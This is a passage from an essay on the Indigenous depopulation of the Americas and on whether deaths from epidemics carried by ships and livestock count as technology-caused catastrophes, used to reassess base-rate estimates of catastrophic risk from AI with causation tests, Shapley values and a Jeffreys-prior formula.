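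A single new disease could therefore kill around a fifth of a population that nobody had enslaved, and smallpox could kill more. But a population that loses a fifth or even a third of its people can recover within a few generations, unless something prevents it.

### Populations that kept their land

Samoa and Hawai'i both had lethal measles epidemics when the disease first arrived. Hawai'i's population fell from possibly 800,000 in 1778 to 40,000 in 1885, though the first figure is at the high end of the estimates. Samoans suffered less. Jones cites Stephen Kunitz, who attributed the difference to Europeans seizing much more land in Hawai'i. More ships also stopped in Hawai'i, so more infections may have arrived there.

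The Navajo of the American Southwest are a more striking case because their population grew steadily after Europeans arrived. Kunitz found that they did better than the neighbouring Hopi, and he thought herding helped them adapt more easily to the pressures that American settlers brought. Living scattered across a large area may also have protected the Navajo, whereas the Hopi lived in compact villages where an infection could spread quickly. The Navajo's growth shows that contact with Old World germs didn't doom every American people, but we can't tell from it how much they benefited from keeping their land and food and how much from living far apart.

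In Peru, the highland region of Huamanga lost only about 20% of its population between 1532 and 1570. Jones reports an explanation that combines a high birth rate, remoteness, shrewd politics and good luck. None of these comparisons isolates one cause, but they all indicate that people who could still feed themselves and raise children had a much better chance of replacing those who died.

### Cocoliztli in Mexico

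The epidemics that the Nahua people of Mexico called cocoliztli, or pest, were among the deadliest of the depopulation, though nobody knows for certain what disease caused them. According to *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002), the first killed 5 to 15 million people between 1545 and 1548, and the second killed another 2 to 2.5 million, about half of those who remained, between 1576 and 1578. Together they could account for between an eighth and almost a third of the 55 million people the Americas are thought to have lost by 1600.

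Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that it was a haemorrhagic fever, a viral illness that causes severe bleeding, and that the virus was native to Mexico and lived in rodents. They give three main reasons:

- Francisco Hernández, a leading physician who saw the 1576 epidemic, described high fever, a black tongue and heavy bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth, often with death in three or four days. They know of no European or African disease in Mexico at the time that fits.
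- Both epidemics mostly spared the warm coasts, although a virus from overseas should have affected coast and highlands alike.
- Tree rings show that both epidemics occurred during the worst drought in north-central Mexico for 600 years. Drought would have crowded rodents around the remaining food and water, where they would infect one another. When rain returned, their numbers would have soared and they would have spread into fields and houses.

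The 1545 cocoliztli epidemic began in a brief wet spell after years of drought. A 1993 hantavirus outbreak in the southwestern United States began in similar conditions, when deer mice increased tenfold. Nine of ten lesser cocoliztli epidemics began in dry years, but this is weaker evidence of a link to drought if most years in the period were dry. No one has found the virus proposed as the cause.

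Ancient DNA suggests a different cause. In a 2018 study, Åshild Vågene and colleagues examined remains from a cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa in Oaxaca, which archaeologists link to the 1545 epidemic. They worked with genetic material from 29 people, according to the magazine Archaeology, which interviewed the team. They found *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes paratyphoid fever, in the teeth of several of these people. Most of the dead in the cemetery were young adults, and their bones showed no sign of violence.

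Vågene and Christina Warinner describe the bacterium as one possible cause of the epidemic in that part of southern Mexico, not as the established cause of cocoliztli everywhere. Their method would have missed an RNA virus such as the one Acuna-Soto proposes. He called the discovery "probably part of the answer, but not the answer". Hernández described the 1576 epidemic, not the one that filled the cemetery, and the two may have been different diseases.

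The bacterium probably came from Europe. *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica* reports it in a young woman who died in Norway about 800 years ago, long before Columbus. Its close relatives infect pigs, and the strains probably adapted to their different hosts within roughly the last 4,000 years. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports that a man fighting for Spain carried the same lineage found in colonial Mexico, though this was a century after the epidemic.

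The newest evidence comes from Guevara Flores, Bravo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient genomic insights into Salmonella enterica Paratyphi C from Central Mexico*. They recovered the bacterium from a woman buried in Mexico City between 1800 and 1940. Her strain and those from the Oaxaca cemetery separated about 516 years ago, near the start of the colonial period, while the Mexican and European lineages separated about 1,400 years ago. They conclude that Europeans brought the bacterium to Mexico, where it then diversified. A date so close to 1492 can't prove this by itself, because a small error would put the split before Columbus, but the Norwegian find makes a European origin much more likely. The bacterium may have caused only some of the deaths.

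If cocoliztli was paratyphoid, ships brought the germ, but if it was a native rodent virus, millions of the deaths in the depopulation can't be attributed to livestock and sailing ships. The conquest could have added to the death toll in either case. Under the encomienda system, which gave Spanish colonists the right to Indigenous people's labour and tribute, workers in fields and mines were overworked and badly fed. Spanish officials also moved scattered villagers into compact towns, where infections could spread more easily. They did this most systematically after 1550, so the policy could have worsened the 1576 epidemic but not the 1545 one. Europeans did not cause the drought, but it would have done more harm to people who also owed labour and tribute.

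### Deaths from disease and deaths from conquest

A hypothetical village illustrates how disease and conquest combined. Smallpox infects 800 of its 1,000 people. In one version, the villagers have food, and enough of them stay well to nurse the sick. In the other, they are hungry and exhausted from forced labour.

| | With food and nursing | Under forced labour |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 800 | 800 |
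| Share of the infected who die | 25% | 50% |
| Deaths from smallpox | 200 | 400 |
| Survivors | 800 | 600 |
| Population change per year afterwards | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| Population after 50 years | about 1,030 | about 470 |

Smallpox is the immediate cause of all 400 deaths under forced labour, but 200 of those people would have lived if they had been free and well fed. One historian can say that disease killed 400 people and another that conquest caused 200 deaths, and both can be right because the 200 are among the 400. Fifty years later the village has about 530 fewer people than it had originally. This loss is larger than the epidemic's death toll because births have not kept up with deaths.

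Hunger causes much of this damage directly. Malnutrition weakens the body's defences, and a lack of vitamin A makes measles more deadly. Infection then suppresses appetite when the body needs more food. Epidemics also caused hunger, because villagers who were ill at planting time had less to eat when the next disease arrived. People who fled lost their crops and could carry the infection with them.

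Births fell for several reasons. Newson points out that epidemics killed many women of childbearing age, and that widowed survivors lost fertile years while they looked for new partners. Small communities had few potential partners, and custom often restricted remarriage. Some infections reduced fertility, and severe stress can stop menstruation. Colonial documents also describe couples abstaining from sex and a rise in abortions and infanticide. Even without a great epidemic, a decline of 1% a year halves a population in 70 years, and a decline of 2.3% a year leaves only a tenth of it after a century.

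Mexico's Indigenous population began to grow again in the 1620s and 1630s, but Peru's did not until after 1750. Mexico was still under Spanish rule when its recovery began, so colonial rule did not make recovery impossible. Both regions had suffered Old World diseases and Spanish conquest, so neither disease nor conquest can explain why Peru's recovery began more than a century later, unless it took a different form there.

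The number of people who would have died without conquest is the hardest to estimate. As a rough guide, one epidemic as deadly as Fiji's would have killed about 12 to 15 million of an original 60.5 million people if it had reached everyone in the Americas. Smallpox, influenza and other diseases would have killed more. But peaceful trade might have spread infections less widely than armies, missions and slave raids did, and populations could have recovered between outbreaks.

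### What historians agree on and what they dispute

Historians broadly agree that introduced infections killed enormous numbers of people. Jones, a leading critic of the virgin-soil account, wrote in 2003 that they had to be assigned a dominant role. Newson considers epidemics essential to any explanation. Historians also widely agree that "no immunity" is misleading if taken literally, and that war, forced labour and lost land increased deaths and slowed recovery.

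The disagreement is mostly about how much disease and conquest each contributed to the deaths. According to Decker, *Beyond Germs* mainly argues that disease was not necessarily the dominant factor, which goes further than Jones did in 2003. That claim may well be true of particular North American peoples. Jones thought it defensible to explain the high death rates everywhere either by a shared biological vulnerability or by shared hunger and upheaval.

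Some historians dispute how severe the epidemics were. Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the smallpox that reached Mexico in 1520 was a mild outbreak, and that later writers had exaggerated it. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* explains that if this epidemic, the best-documented virgin-soil epidemic, never happened on the supposed scale, it becomes much harder to assume such epidemics elsewhere. If Brooks is right, much of Mexico's early population decline also needs another explanation. How far diseases spread ahead of Europeans is uncertain too, especially in Amazonia and the interior of North America, where decades or centuries passed before anyone wrote down how many people lived there.

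## When deaths count as caused by a technology

The smallpox epidemic that struck Mexico in 1520 depended on a virus, ships to carry it and an invasion that brought the ships. Anyone who gives each catastrophe in a list one heading would naturally file this one under "epidemic". Someone who then searches the list for catastrophes caused by technology will miss it, however large a part the ships played.

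### Steinhardt's catalogue

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of the deadliest events to estimate how often catastrophes happen. He divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. He also looked at technological disasters, but left them out because their death tolls were much smaller.

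A stricter list includes only the 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven of them began after 1500, which gives a frequency of about 2% a year. Steinhardt found that among these large events, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so an event that kills 10% of humanity should be a tenth as common as one that kills 1%. That gives 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

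The 10% figure is an extrapolation, since none of the 11 events after 1500 killed more than about 3%. Only the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian killed more than 10%. The strict list covers roughly 2,250 years, so two such events would be a rate of about 0.1% a year, half his estimate, although early records probably miss some events. He found no clear change in frequency between 1500 and 1900. He suspects better records explain the apparent rise between 1850 and 1950, and he notes a calmer period since then.

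Steinhardt concludes that the mere presence of technology can't raise the risk far above this base rate, because people have developed many technologies and "none has caused a catastrophe in the sense defined above". He treats this as a reason to lower the starting estimate for AI. But he thinks AI resembles things that have caused catastrophes, such as germs that copy themselves and people who act in large groups. He expects it to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

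The American epidemics are in his tables. A draft of the post, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, has these entries:

| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | 6 million | 1.3% | Epidemic |
| Cocoliztli in Mexico | 1545–48 | 9 million | 1.7% | Epidemic |
| European colonization of the Americas | 1492–1691 | 26 million | 5.2% | War in one table, disease in another |

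The two Mexican epidemics are on the strict list. The colonization entry appears only in older working tables at the end of the draft, and colonization lasted far too long for the strict list. The entry's 26 million deaths are about half of the 54.5 million that Koch and colleagues estimated, and may include the two epidemics, which have separate rows in the same table. Steinhardt attributes most deaths during colonization to disease, which fits the label "disease" better than "war".

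So at least one event that depended on ocean shipping meets his definition of a catastrophe. His claim about technology can be true only if the ships didn't cause that event. He acknowledges that many catastrophes had several causes, and he lists the Taiping Rebellion in China twice, once as a war and once as a famine. But "technology" isn't one of his types of catastrophe, so he couldn't list an event as both an epidemic and a technological catastrophe.

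In a 2023 thread on the forum MetaFilter, *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time*, anonymous readers raised a similar objection about later events. One doubted that the catastrophes since the mid-nineteenth century were independent of the industrial revolution. Another pointed out that railways let governments move troops into a starving region and food out of it. Both commented in passing and gave no data, but they identified a real gap in the classification.

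Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt writes that technology does not seem to be a "direct culprit" in most human catastrophes. This claim is narrower and easier to defend. Whether direct responsibility is the right standard depends on the attribution rule, a stated test for when deaths count as caused by a technology.

### Four attribution rules

Courts have long needed tests of causation because they must decide who pays for a harm that had several causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* surveys the tests that English-speaking courts use. These tests are a useful starting point, but courts use them to judge what people did, and a good rule for assigning blame may not suit forecasting.

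A **but-for cause** is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Ocean-going ships were clearly a but-for cause of the measles and smallpox deaths in the Americas, because the diseases had no other practical way across the Atlantic. Bekar and colleagues argue that nothing could have replaced the three-masted ship until the iron steamship. If they are right, a world without three-masted ships might have had no regular crossings until the nineteenth century, when doctors could already vaccinate against smallpox.

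Measles probably came from cattle, but smallpox and tuberculosis probably did not. Under the rule, animal domestication therefore counts as a cause of the measles deaths and perhaps some others, but not of the whole depopulation. Plant domestication played a larger part, because both measles and smallpox needed the large populations that grain fed.

The main objection to the rule is that it counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were both probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, yet few people would call either one a cause. The rule would also count rope and sailcloth as causes of the American epidemics, because the ships needed them to cross the ocean.

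The but-for test can also count too few deaths. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so under the test neither caused the loss, a result that courts reject. Similarly, someone in the Americas who escaped measles might have died of smallpox a few years later. The more diseases the ships brought, the fewer deaths the test would attribute to any one disease, or to the animals it came from. It would still attribute these deaths to the ships, because they brought all of the diseases.

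Courts often reduce the first problem by also requiring that the act made the harm more likely. If a railway company negligently delays a train and a flood later hits it, the delay was necessary for the accident, but delays don't generally make trains more likely to be hit by floods. Regular ocean crossings made epidemics in the Americas far more likely, and keeping cattle made a human form of a cattle virus more likely. With this condition, the but-for rule is the best of the four for a base rate, because a forecaster wants to know how often deaths on this scale depended on a new technology.

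**Direct cause.** The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later event breaks the causal chain between an act and a harm if it is a free, informed and voluntary human act, or an abnormal natural event or coincidence. This matches how people usually talk. If a shop sells a knife and the buyer stabs someone, most people blame the buyer.

In law, a later act generally breaks the chain of causation only if the person was highly culpable for the harm, usually because he intended it. Applied to ships, this rule excludes deaths from violence but not deaths from disease. Soldiers and slave owners chose their actions, so the people they killed don't count as deaths caused by ships. A sailor who unknowingly brought smallpox ashore made no such choice.

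The victims' lack of immunity doesn't stop their deaths from counting as caused by the technology either. Under the legal thin-skull rule, if someone hits a man with an unusually thin skull and the blow kills him, the person who hit him legally caused the death, because the weakness was there before the blow.

Animal domestication is harder to count as a cause of these deaths than ocean shipping is. About nine thousand years passed between the domestication of cattle and the first measles in the Americas. Lawyers often give a cause less weight after a long time, even when no dramatic event came between it and the harm. The argument against applying this to technologies is that a slow effect may be just as real and as large as a fast one. A rule that ignored effects after a few centuries would also leave out most of farming's effects on human life, good or bad.

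Steinhardt's "direct culprit" seems to mean something stricter, since his example is nuclear war, in which the weapon itself kills people. Hardly any of the 24 general-purpose technologies could kill 1% of humanity that way, so the fact that they haven't is little reassurance about AI.

The rule of **harm from ordinary use** counts the deaths that follow when people use a technology for its normal purposes, and excludes accidents and deliberate misuse. It attributes epidemic deaths to both ocean shipping and animal domestication. Ocean-going ships are meant to carry people quickly between continents, and any infection on board travels with them. Keeping animals ordinarily involves milking cows, butchering sheep and living close to both, which exposes people to the animals' infections.

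The best argument for the rule is that such harms are especially hard to avoid. Better engineering can prevent many accidents and policing some crimes, but an infected passenger on a sound, lawful ship is a danger even if everyone does their job.

Excluding misuse is difficult because it is unclear where ordinary use ends. A defender of ships might call conquest and the slave trade misuse, but Bekar and colleagues list war among the ship's uses when they argue that ships belong in the class. Excluding misuse also makes the base rate less useful. People who worry about AI often worry that someone will use it to do harm, and a record that excludes every deliberate harm gives them no reason to worry less about that.

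**Foreseeability.** Courts often ask whether a person could have foreseen the harm when they acted. The first herders could not have foreseen measles or an epidemic in Mexico, and the builders of the first three-masted ships could not have known that the people across the Atlantic had never had smallpox. But by 1875, when HMS *Dido* brought measles to Fiji, officials could have foreseen the danger and quarantined the ship.

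Foreseeability is mainly a test of blame. There is a reasonable case for using it with AI, because researchers and governments look for AI's dangers in advance, so disasters nobody could have foreseen may be a poor guide to its risks. But an insurer who wants to know how often houses burn down counts the fires nobody foresaw. And if Cowen is right that people can't foresee what major technologies will lead to, the test would exclude the deaths from nearly all of them, however many there were.

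### Whether the ship was only a route

One reply is that a virus, which is a natural agent, caused the smallpox deaths, and the ship was only the route it took. This reply has some force because the virus spread mostly on its own. Unlike a cargo of iron, it multiplied after it came ashore, so one crossing could start an epidemic that spread across a region, including to towns that no European ship ever reached.

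But the virus alone can't explain why Mexico had its first smallpox epidemic in 1520 and not in 1320. Smallpox had circulated in the Old World for many centuries without killing anyone in the Americas. By the early sixteenth century, ships were crossing the Atlantic regularly, and any explanation of the timing has to include them.

Critics of AI also often fear indirect harms. Steinhardt suggests, for example, that AI might speed up the creation of engineered pathogens, make mass surveillance easier, or cause political unrest by putting people out of work. A pathogen would do the killing in the first case, and governments or crowds would do the harm in the others. If ships aren't responsible for smallpox deaths because a virus did the killing, then an AI system that helped someone design a virus isn't responsible for the deaths that virus causes.

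Steinhardt adds that counting these contributions is arguably double-counting. This is a fair concern when adding the risk from AI to the risk from pandemics, because both figures could include the same deaths. But it doesn't show that AI would have played no part in those deaths. Counting each event once in the total, while still recording every technology it depended on, avoids the problem.

A defender of the no-catastrophe argument can keep the strict standard, but then has to apply it to AI as well. The record would support the claim that new technologies rarely kill a large share of humanity directly, but it would not show how often they do so through germs, wars or governments.

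### Dividing the deaths among joint causes

Even a clear rule leaves the problem of how much to charge to each cause. Suppose that the American depopulation had three causes: diseases from livestock, ships and conquest. The following numbers are invented, and they treat all the diseases as if they came from livestock, which is more than the evidence supports:

- All three causes together kill 56 million people.
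- Diseases and ships without conquest, as in peaceful trade, kill 30 million.
- Ships and conquest without the diseases kill 10 million.
- Every other combination kills nobody, because without ships neither the diseases nor the conquerors arrive.

The but-for rule attributes to each cause the deaths that would not have happened without it. Without ships, none of the 56 million people would have died, so ships account for all 56 million deaths. Without the diseases, 10 million would still have died, so the diseases account for 46 million. Without conquest, 30 million would still have died, so conquest accounts for 26 million. The three figures add up to 128 million, more than twice the number who died.

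The arithmetic is correct, because a death that needed all three causes appears in all three figures. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives a simple example from charity. Two people each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Each can truthfully claim that all 15 units depended on their gift, so their claims add up to 30 units even though the project produced only 15.

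The Shapley value, a method from the branch of mathematics called cooperative game theory, avoids this. It works as follows:

1. List every order in which the causes could arrive.
2. In each order, charge each cause with the deaths that its arrival adds.
3. Average the charges over all the orders.

Three causes can arrive in six orders. The figures are in millions of deaths:

| Order of arrival | Diseases | Ships | Conquest |
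|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, ships, conquest | 0 | 30 | 26 |
| Diseases, conquest, ships | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Ships, diseases, conquest | 30 | 0 | 26 |
| Ships, conquest, diseases | 46 | 0 | 10 |
| Conquest, diseases, ships | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Conquest, ships, diseases | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20.3** | **25.3** | **10.3** |

In the first row, the diseases come first and add no deaths, because they kill nobody in the Americas until something carries them there. The ships then raise the toll from 0 to 30 million, and conquest raises it from 30 to 56 million. This is roughly the order in which the causes appeared in history, but using it alone would attribute no deaths to the diseases. Averaging over all six orders keeps the result from depending on which cause came first. The averages add up to 56 million, apart from rounding.

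Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose that courts use the Shapley value to divide damages among several wrongdoers. They show that a weighted version matches a two-step procedure in American legal guidance, which divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. A historian could use such weights to assign a larger share of the deaths to the conquerors than to the ships, because only the conquerors made choices.

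In a separate article, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez also apply the method to harms that more than one cause would have been enough to produce. If either of the two fires alone would have destroyed the house, the but-for rule attributes none of the damage to either fire, while the Shapley value attributes half to each.

In the invented example, the share of deaths attributed to ships doesn't depend much on the dispute over conquest. If diseases and ships without conquest would have killed only 12 million people, and the other numbers stayed the same, conquest's share would rise from 10.3 to 16.3 million, but the ships' share would fall only from 25.3 to 22.3 million. Ships keep a large share because neither the diseases nor the conquerors could have arrived without them.

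The shares depend on how one divides up the causes. Of the 56 million deaths, 30 million required only diseases and ships, 10 million required only ships and conquest, and the other 16 million required all three. The Shapley value splits each group equally among the causes it required, so ships get 15 + 5 + 5.3 = 25.3 million.

If we split "ships" into two causes, hulls and navigation, and assume that every crossing needed both, the groups of 30 million and 10 million deaths now have three causes each, and the group of 16 million has four. Hulls and navigation each get 10 + 3.3 + 4 = 17.3 million deaths, for a total of 34.7 million. The share for diseases falls from 20.3 million to 14 million, although the history is the same.

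Sempere found the same problem in an invented vaccination campaign. A charity's share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counted the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one. His sequel, *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020), outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing value among causes, which he compares to Arrow's theorem about the limits of voting systems.

A base rate also requires a count of events, which dividing the deaths among causes doesn't provide. The first version of the example assigns about 45% of the deaths to ships. A forecaster could count that as one catastrophe, 0.45 of one, or none. Counting it as one seems best when the technology was necessary for nearly all the deaths, as ships were. A fraction would be fairer for livestock, whose real share is smaller and less certain than in the example.

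### The Black Death and the 1918 influenza

If smallpox deaths count as caused by ships because ships carried the disease, then deaths from other epidemics that ships carried must count too. The Black Death is the largest event in Steinhardt's table, with 122 million deaths, or 27% of humanity. The bacterium came from central Asia, and ships probably brought it to much of Europe.

Bauch and Büntgen (2025), in *Climate-driven changes in Mediterranean grain trade mitigated famine*, argue that the climate worsened after a volcanic eruption and that famine followed around the Mediterranean. Italian cities then imported grain from the Black Sea. According to Nature Asia (2025), the arrival dates of grain ships and plague suggest that the ships also carried infected fleas, which grain shipments may then have taken to inland cities such as Padua. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes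 across Europe* reports that plague hardly spread in north-western Italy, which did not depend on grain from overseas.

Shipping is a weaker but-for cause of Europe's plague deaths than of smallpox deaths in the Americas, because no ocean separated Europe from the source. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* describes plague moving through the Il-Khanate, the Mongol state centred on Iran, and reaching Baghdad in the summer of 1347. Plague reached Sicily by ship that October. Without ships, it might still have entered Europe overland, though probably later. Ships help to explain when and where plague struck, but we can't say how many of the deaths depended on them.

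Applied consistently, the rule therefore attributes some Black Death deaths to medieval merchant ships. Those ships aren't on the economists' list, so the Black Death is a test of the rule but doesn't much change the count for listed technologies.

The 1918 influenza matters more for the count, because the iron steamship and the railway are on the list. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* gives an estimate of 50 to 100 million deaths, which would be about 3–5% of humanity. Steinhardt's table has 41 million, or 2.2%. Both shares are well above 1%, and the deaths came within about two years. Troop ships carried the virus between continents, and railways may have spread it inland from the ports.

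The Pacific is an unusually good test of what happened where ships could not deliver the virus. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 territories. American Samoa held everyone on arriving ships for five days before letting them land. It kept the virus out until 1920 and recorded no influenza deaths among about 8,000 people. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost 19–22% of its population to influenza. Food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic there worse, but a difference that large is strong evidence that the deaths depended on a ship bringing the virus.

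The same test doesn't work for the whole world. In Europe, Asia and North America, the virus could also have spread by road, only more slowly. How many deaths count as caused by steamships depends largely on what we imagine in their place. Without any ships, influenza could not have crossed the Atlantic. On sailing ships, some outbreaks would have ended before landfall, but others might have lasted because hardly anyone was immune to the new strain. Delay itself might have saved lives. McLeod and colleagues found lower death rates where quarantine had postponed the epidemic, although they couldn't establish why.

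People in 1918 also foresaw the danger. *Public Health in a Federation* describes troop ships returning from Europe as the greatest threat to Australia, which quarantined ships for seven days if they had called at South African or New Zealand ports. Many other countries imposed quarantines, but *Back to the Future* reports that most attempts failed, because the virus had already arrived or because infected passengers had no symptoms yet. This is a problem for anyone who excludes the early American epidemics as unforeseeable, because the same rule would count the deaths from the 1918 pandemic even though the warning did most countries little good.

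A defender of the base-rate argument can exclude livestock, sailing ships and the Black Death by counting only technologies invented after 1750. But that still leaves the 1918 influenza pandemic, which steamships and railways helped spread.

Critics of the no-catastrophe argument also face a consistency problem. If a technology causes every catastrophe that could not have happened without it, then plant domestication caused nearly every catastrophe on Steinhardt's list, since the cities and armies involved could not have existed without farming. A rule that attributes nearly every catastrophe to one technology can't help predict what the next one will do. The rule is more useful if it also requires that the technology made that kind of event more likely. Fast, crowded transport makes a worldwide epidemic more likely. It is harder to judge whether railways make famine more likely, because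 a train can carry grain into a starving district as easily as out of it.

### Whether benefits cancel the deaths

Anyone who counts epidemics as a harm of farming should also count the people it fed as a benefit. By 1500 the world had far more people than hunting and gathering could have supported. Subtracting the deaths from this gain does not show that farming caused no catastrophe.

Subtracting a technology's benefits from its death toll is a mistake when estimating a base rate, because the base rate measures how often such technologies are followed by mass mortality. Similarly, an insurer estimating how often houses burn doesn't subtract the people whom stoves kept warm. The benefits matter when judging whether people should have adopted the technology.

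Counting gross deaths also doesn't make farming look worse just because it increased the population. The threshold for a mass-mortality catastrophe is a share of the world's population, so it rises as the population grows. A one percent threshold would be 50,000 deaths in a population of 5 million and 5 million deaths in a population of 500 million.

Net harm makes most sense when the same people receive the benefit and suffer the harm. Venetian sources credit the imported grain with saving the city from starvation, even though the ships may also have brought the plague. Suppose that famine would have killed 15,000 people in a city of 100,000, and that the grain prevented this but the plague killed 40,000. The gross harm is 40,000 deaths and the net harm is 25,000. (These numbers are invented.)

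The American case is different because the benefits went largely to other people. Ships took maize and potatoes to the Old World, where they eventually fed many people, but this didn't help those who had died in Mexico. Many of the people whom farming and the new crops supported would otherwise never have been born, and philosophers disagree about whether creating a life can make up for a death.

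A forecast of the total risk people face should include the catastrophes that technology prevented. Steinhardt counts nine major famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, and thinks that better food production and storage plausibly explain part of the decline. If new technologies cause epidemics but prevent as many famines, catastrophes overall may not become more frequent. But that would not support the claim that no earlier general-purpose technology caused a catastrophe, because preventing famines in one century doesn't change whether a technology caused an epidemic in another.

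## What counting these epidemics does to the estimate

If ships count as a cause of the smallpox deaths in Mexico, the record of general-purpose technologies includes at least one mass-mortality catastrophe. Under a standard formula, the estimated rate of such catastrophes then rises from 2% per technology to 6%. It rises to 10% if animal domestication counts as well. The estimated rate of human extinction doesn't change. All of these figures are based on only 24 cases, so they also depend heavily on what the forecaster assumed before looking at the record.

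### The formula

The obvious estimate of the risk is the share of past technologies that caused a catastrophe. If none of 24 did, that share is zero, but this doesn't mean there is no risk. If each technology had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 29% chance that none of the 24 did (0.95^24 = 0.29).

The margin of error that most statistics textbooks teach doesn't solve this. When the observed share is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero too, as though 24 cases had settled the question. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook method is erratic even with much larger samples. For small ones they recommend either of two alternatives, one of which uses a Jeffreys prior. A prior describes what someone believes before seeing the data, and statisticians often use this one when they want to assume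 little. It works as follows:

1. Treat each technology as a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of causing a catastrophe.
2. Before looking at the record, give each possible value of p a weight proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weights are highest near 0 and 1, and the average value of p is 50%.
3. Update the weights on a record of k catastrophes in n technologies. They now follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5.
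4. Take the average of that curve:

expected rate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

This amounts to adding one imaginary technology to the list and charging it with half a catastrophe. For the economists' 24 technologies, the formula and the 95% ranges that Brown and colleagues tabulate give:

| Catastrophes counted | Observed share | Expected rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 0–9.8% |
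| One, if the epidemics are a single joint event | 4.2% | 6% | 0.4–17.9% |
| Two, if livestock and ships are each charged | 8.3% | 10% | 1.8–24.1% |

The ranges overlap too much to tell from the record whether the rate is 2% or 9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older and more conservative method, gives about 1% to 27% for two in 24. Brown and colleagues consider it wastefully wide, but in either range the highest plausible rate is more than ten times the lowest.

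These are rates of mass mortality per technology over the technology's whole history, which is about ten thousand years for livestock. So a rate of 6% doesn't mean AI has a 6% chance of killing a large share of humanity in the next decade.

### Choosing between none, one and two

Whether the epidemics count depends on the threshold. If the threshold is the death of 1% of humanity within a decade, the smallpox epidemic of 1520 qualifies only if Mexico had a large population. If it is 10%, none of the American epidemics qualifies, so the count is still none in 24.

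The threshold also affects whether livestock belongs in the count. Smallpox in Mexico is the best candidate for a fast catastrophe, but it probably can't be attributed to livestock. The case for counting livestock therefore depends on the slower depopulation, in which measles was one of several diseases.

Whether to enter one or two catastrophes in the formula depends partly on the question. One is the right count for estimating how many catastrophes to expect per new technology, because the Americas were depopulated once. Someone estimating how likely the next technology is to contribute to a catastrophe could enter two. But the formula treats the 24 outcomes as independent, and the outcomes for domestication and shipping aren't, since a cattle virus could not have killed anyone in Mexico without ships. Entering both counts one piece of history as two pieces of evidence. One is the better-supported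 count, so 6% is a more reasonable estimate than 10%.

A forecaster who is unsure how many technologies to hold responsible for these epidemics can use the expected count. If she gives a 40% chance to none, 40% to one and 20% to two, the expected count is 0.8, and the formula gives 1.3 ÷ 25, or 5.2%. The same method works for a technology that was only partly responsible.

### Freitas-Groff's estimate for threatening inventions

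The researcher Zach Freitas-Groff had already applied the formula to extinction in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. For one class, he picked the inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story about how they might have risked something like extinction. None had caused it, so k is zero and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (2 + 2n).

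He counted the inventions in three ways. The numbers in the second column follow from his fifty-year results.

| What he counted | Number | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | about 81 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | about 9 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Past inventions, at the rate that emerging technologies seem threatening now | about 7 | 5.9% | 6.3% |

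The fifty-year figures are slightly higher because fewer inventions have been around for fifty years, and a smaller sample without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety.

Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are probably too high and should perhaps serve as upper bounds. They start from even odds and leave out other evidence, such as humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He also calculated the rate at which a clean record would have only a 1% chance of occurring. He regards the results, which range from 5.5% to 49%, as definite upper bounds. The same calculation for 24 technologies gives about 17%.

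He counts only extinctions, so adding smallpox and measles to the record would not change any of his figures. The tenfold gap between 0.6% and 6.3% comes entirely from how he defined a threatening invention. The economists' estimate also depends on which inventions are listed. If a forecaster used the "hundred major inventions" of Scott Alexander's version instead of 24 technologies, the formula would give 0.5% with no catastrophe and 2.5% with two. A longer list would probably also contain more candidates for catastrophe, so the forecaster could not assume that the count would still be two.

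### How much comes from the prior

With no cases, the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 1, or 50%. Someone using it in 9000 BC would have given even odds that the first general-purpose technology would cause a mass-mortality catastrophe. Few people would find that reasonable, and with only 24 cases, this starting point still affects the estimate.

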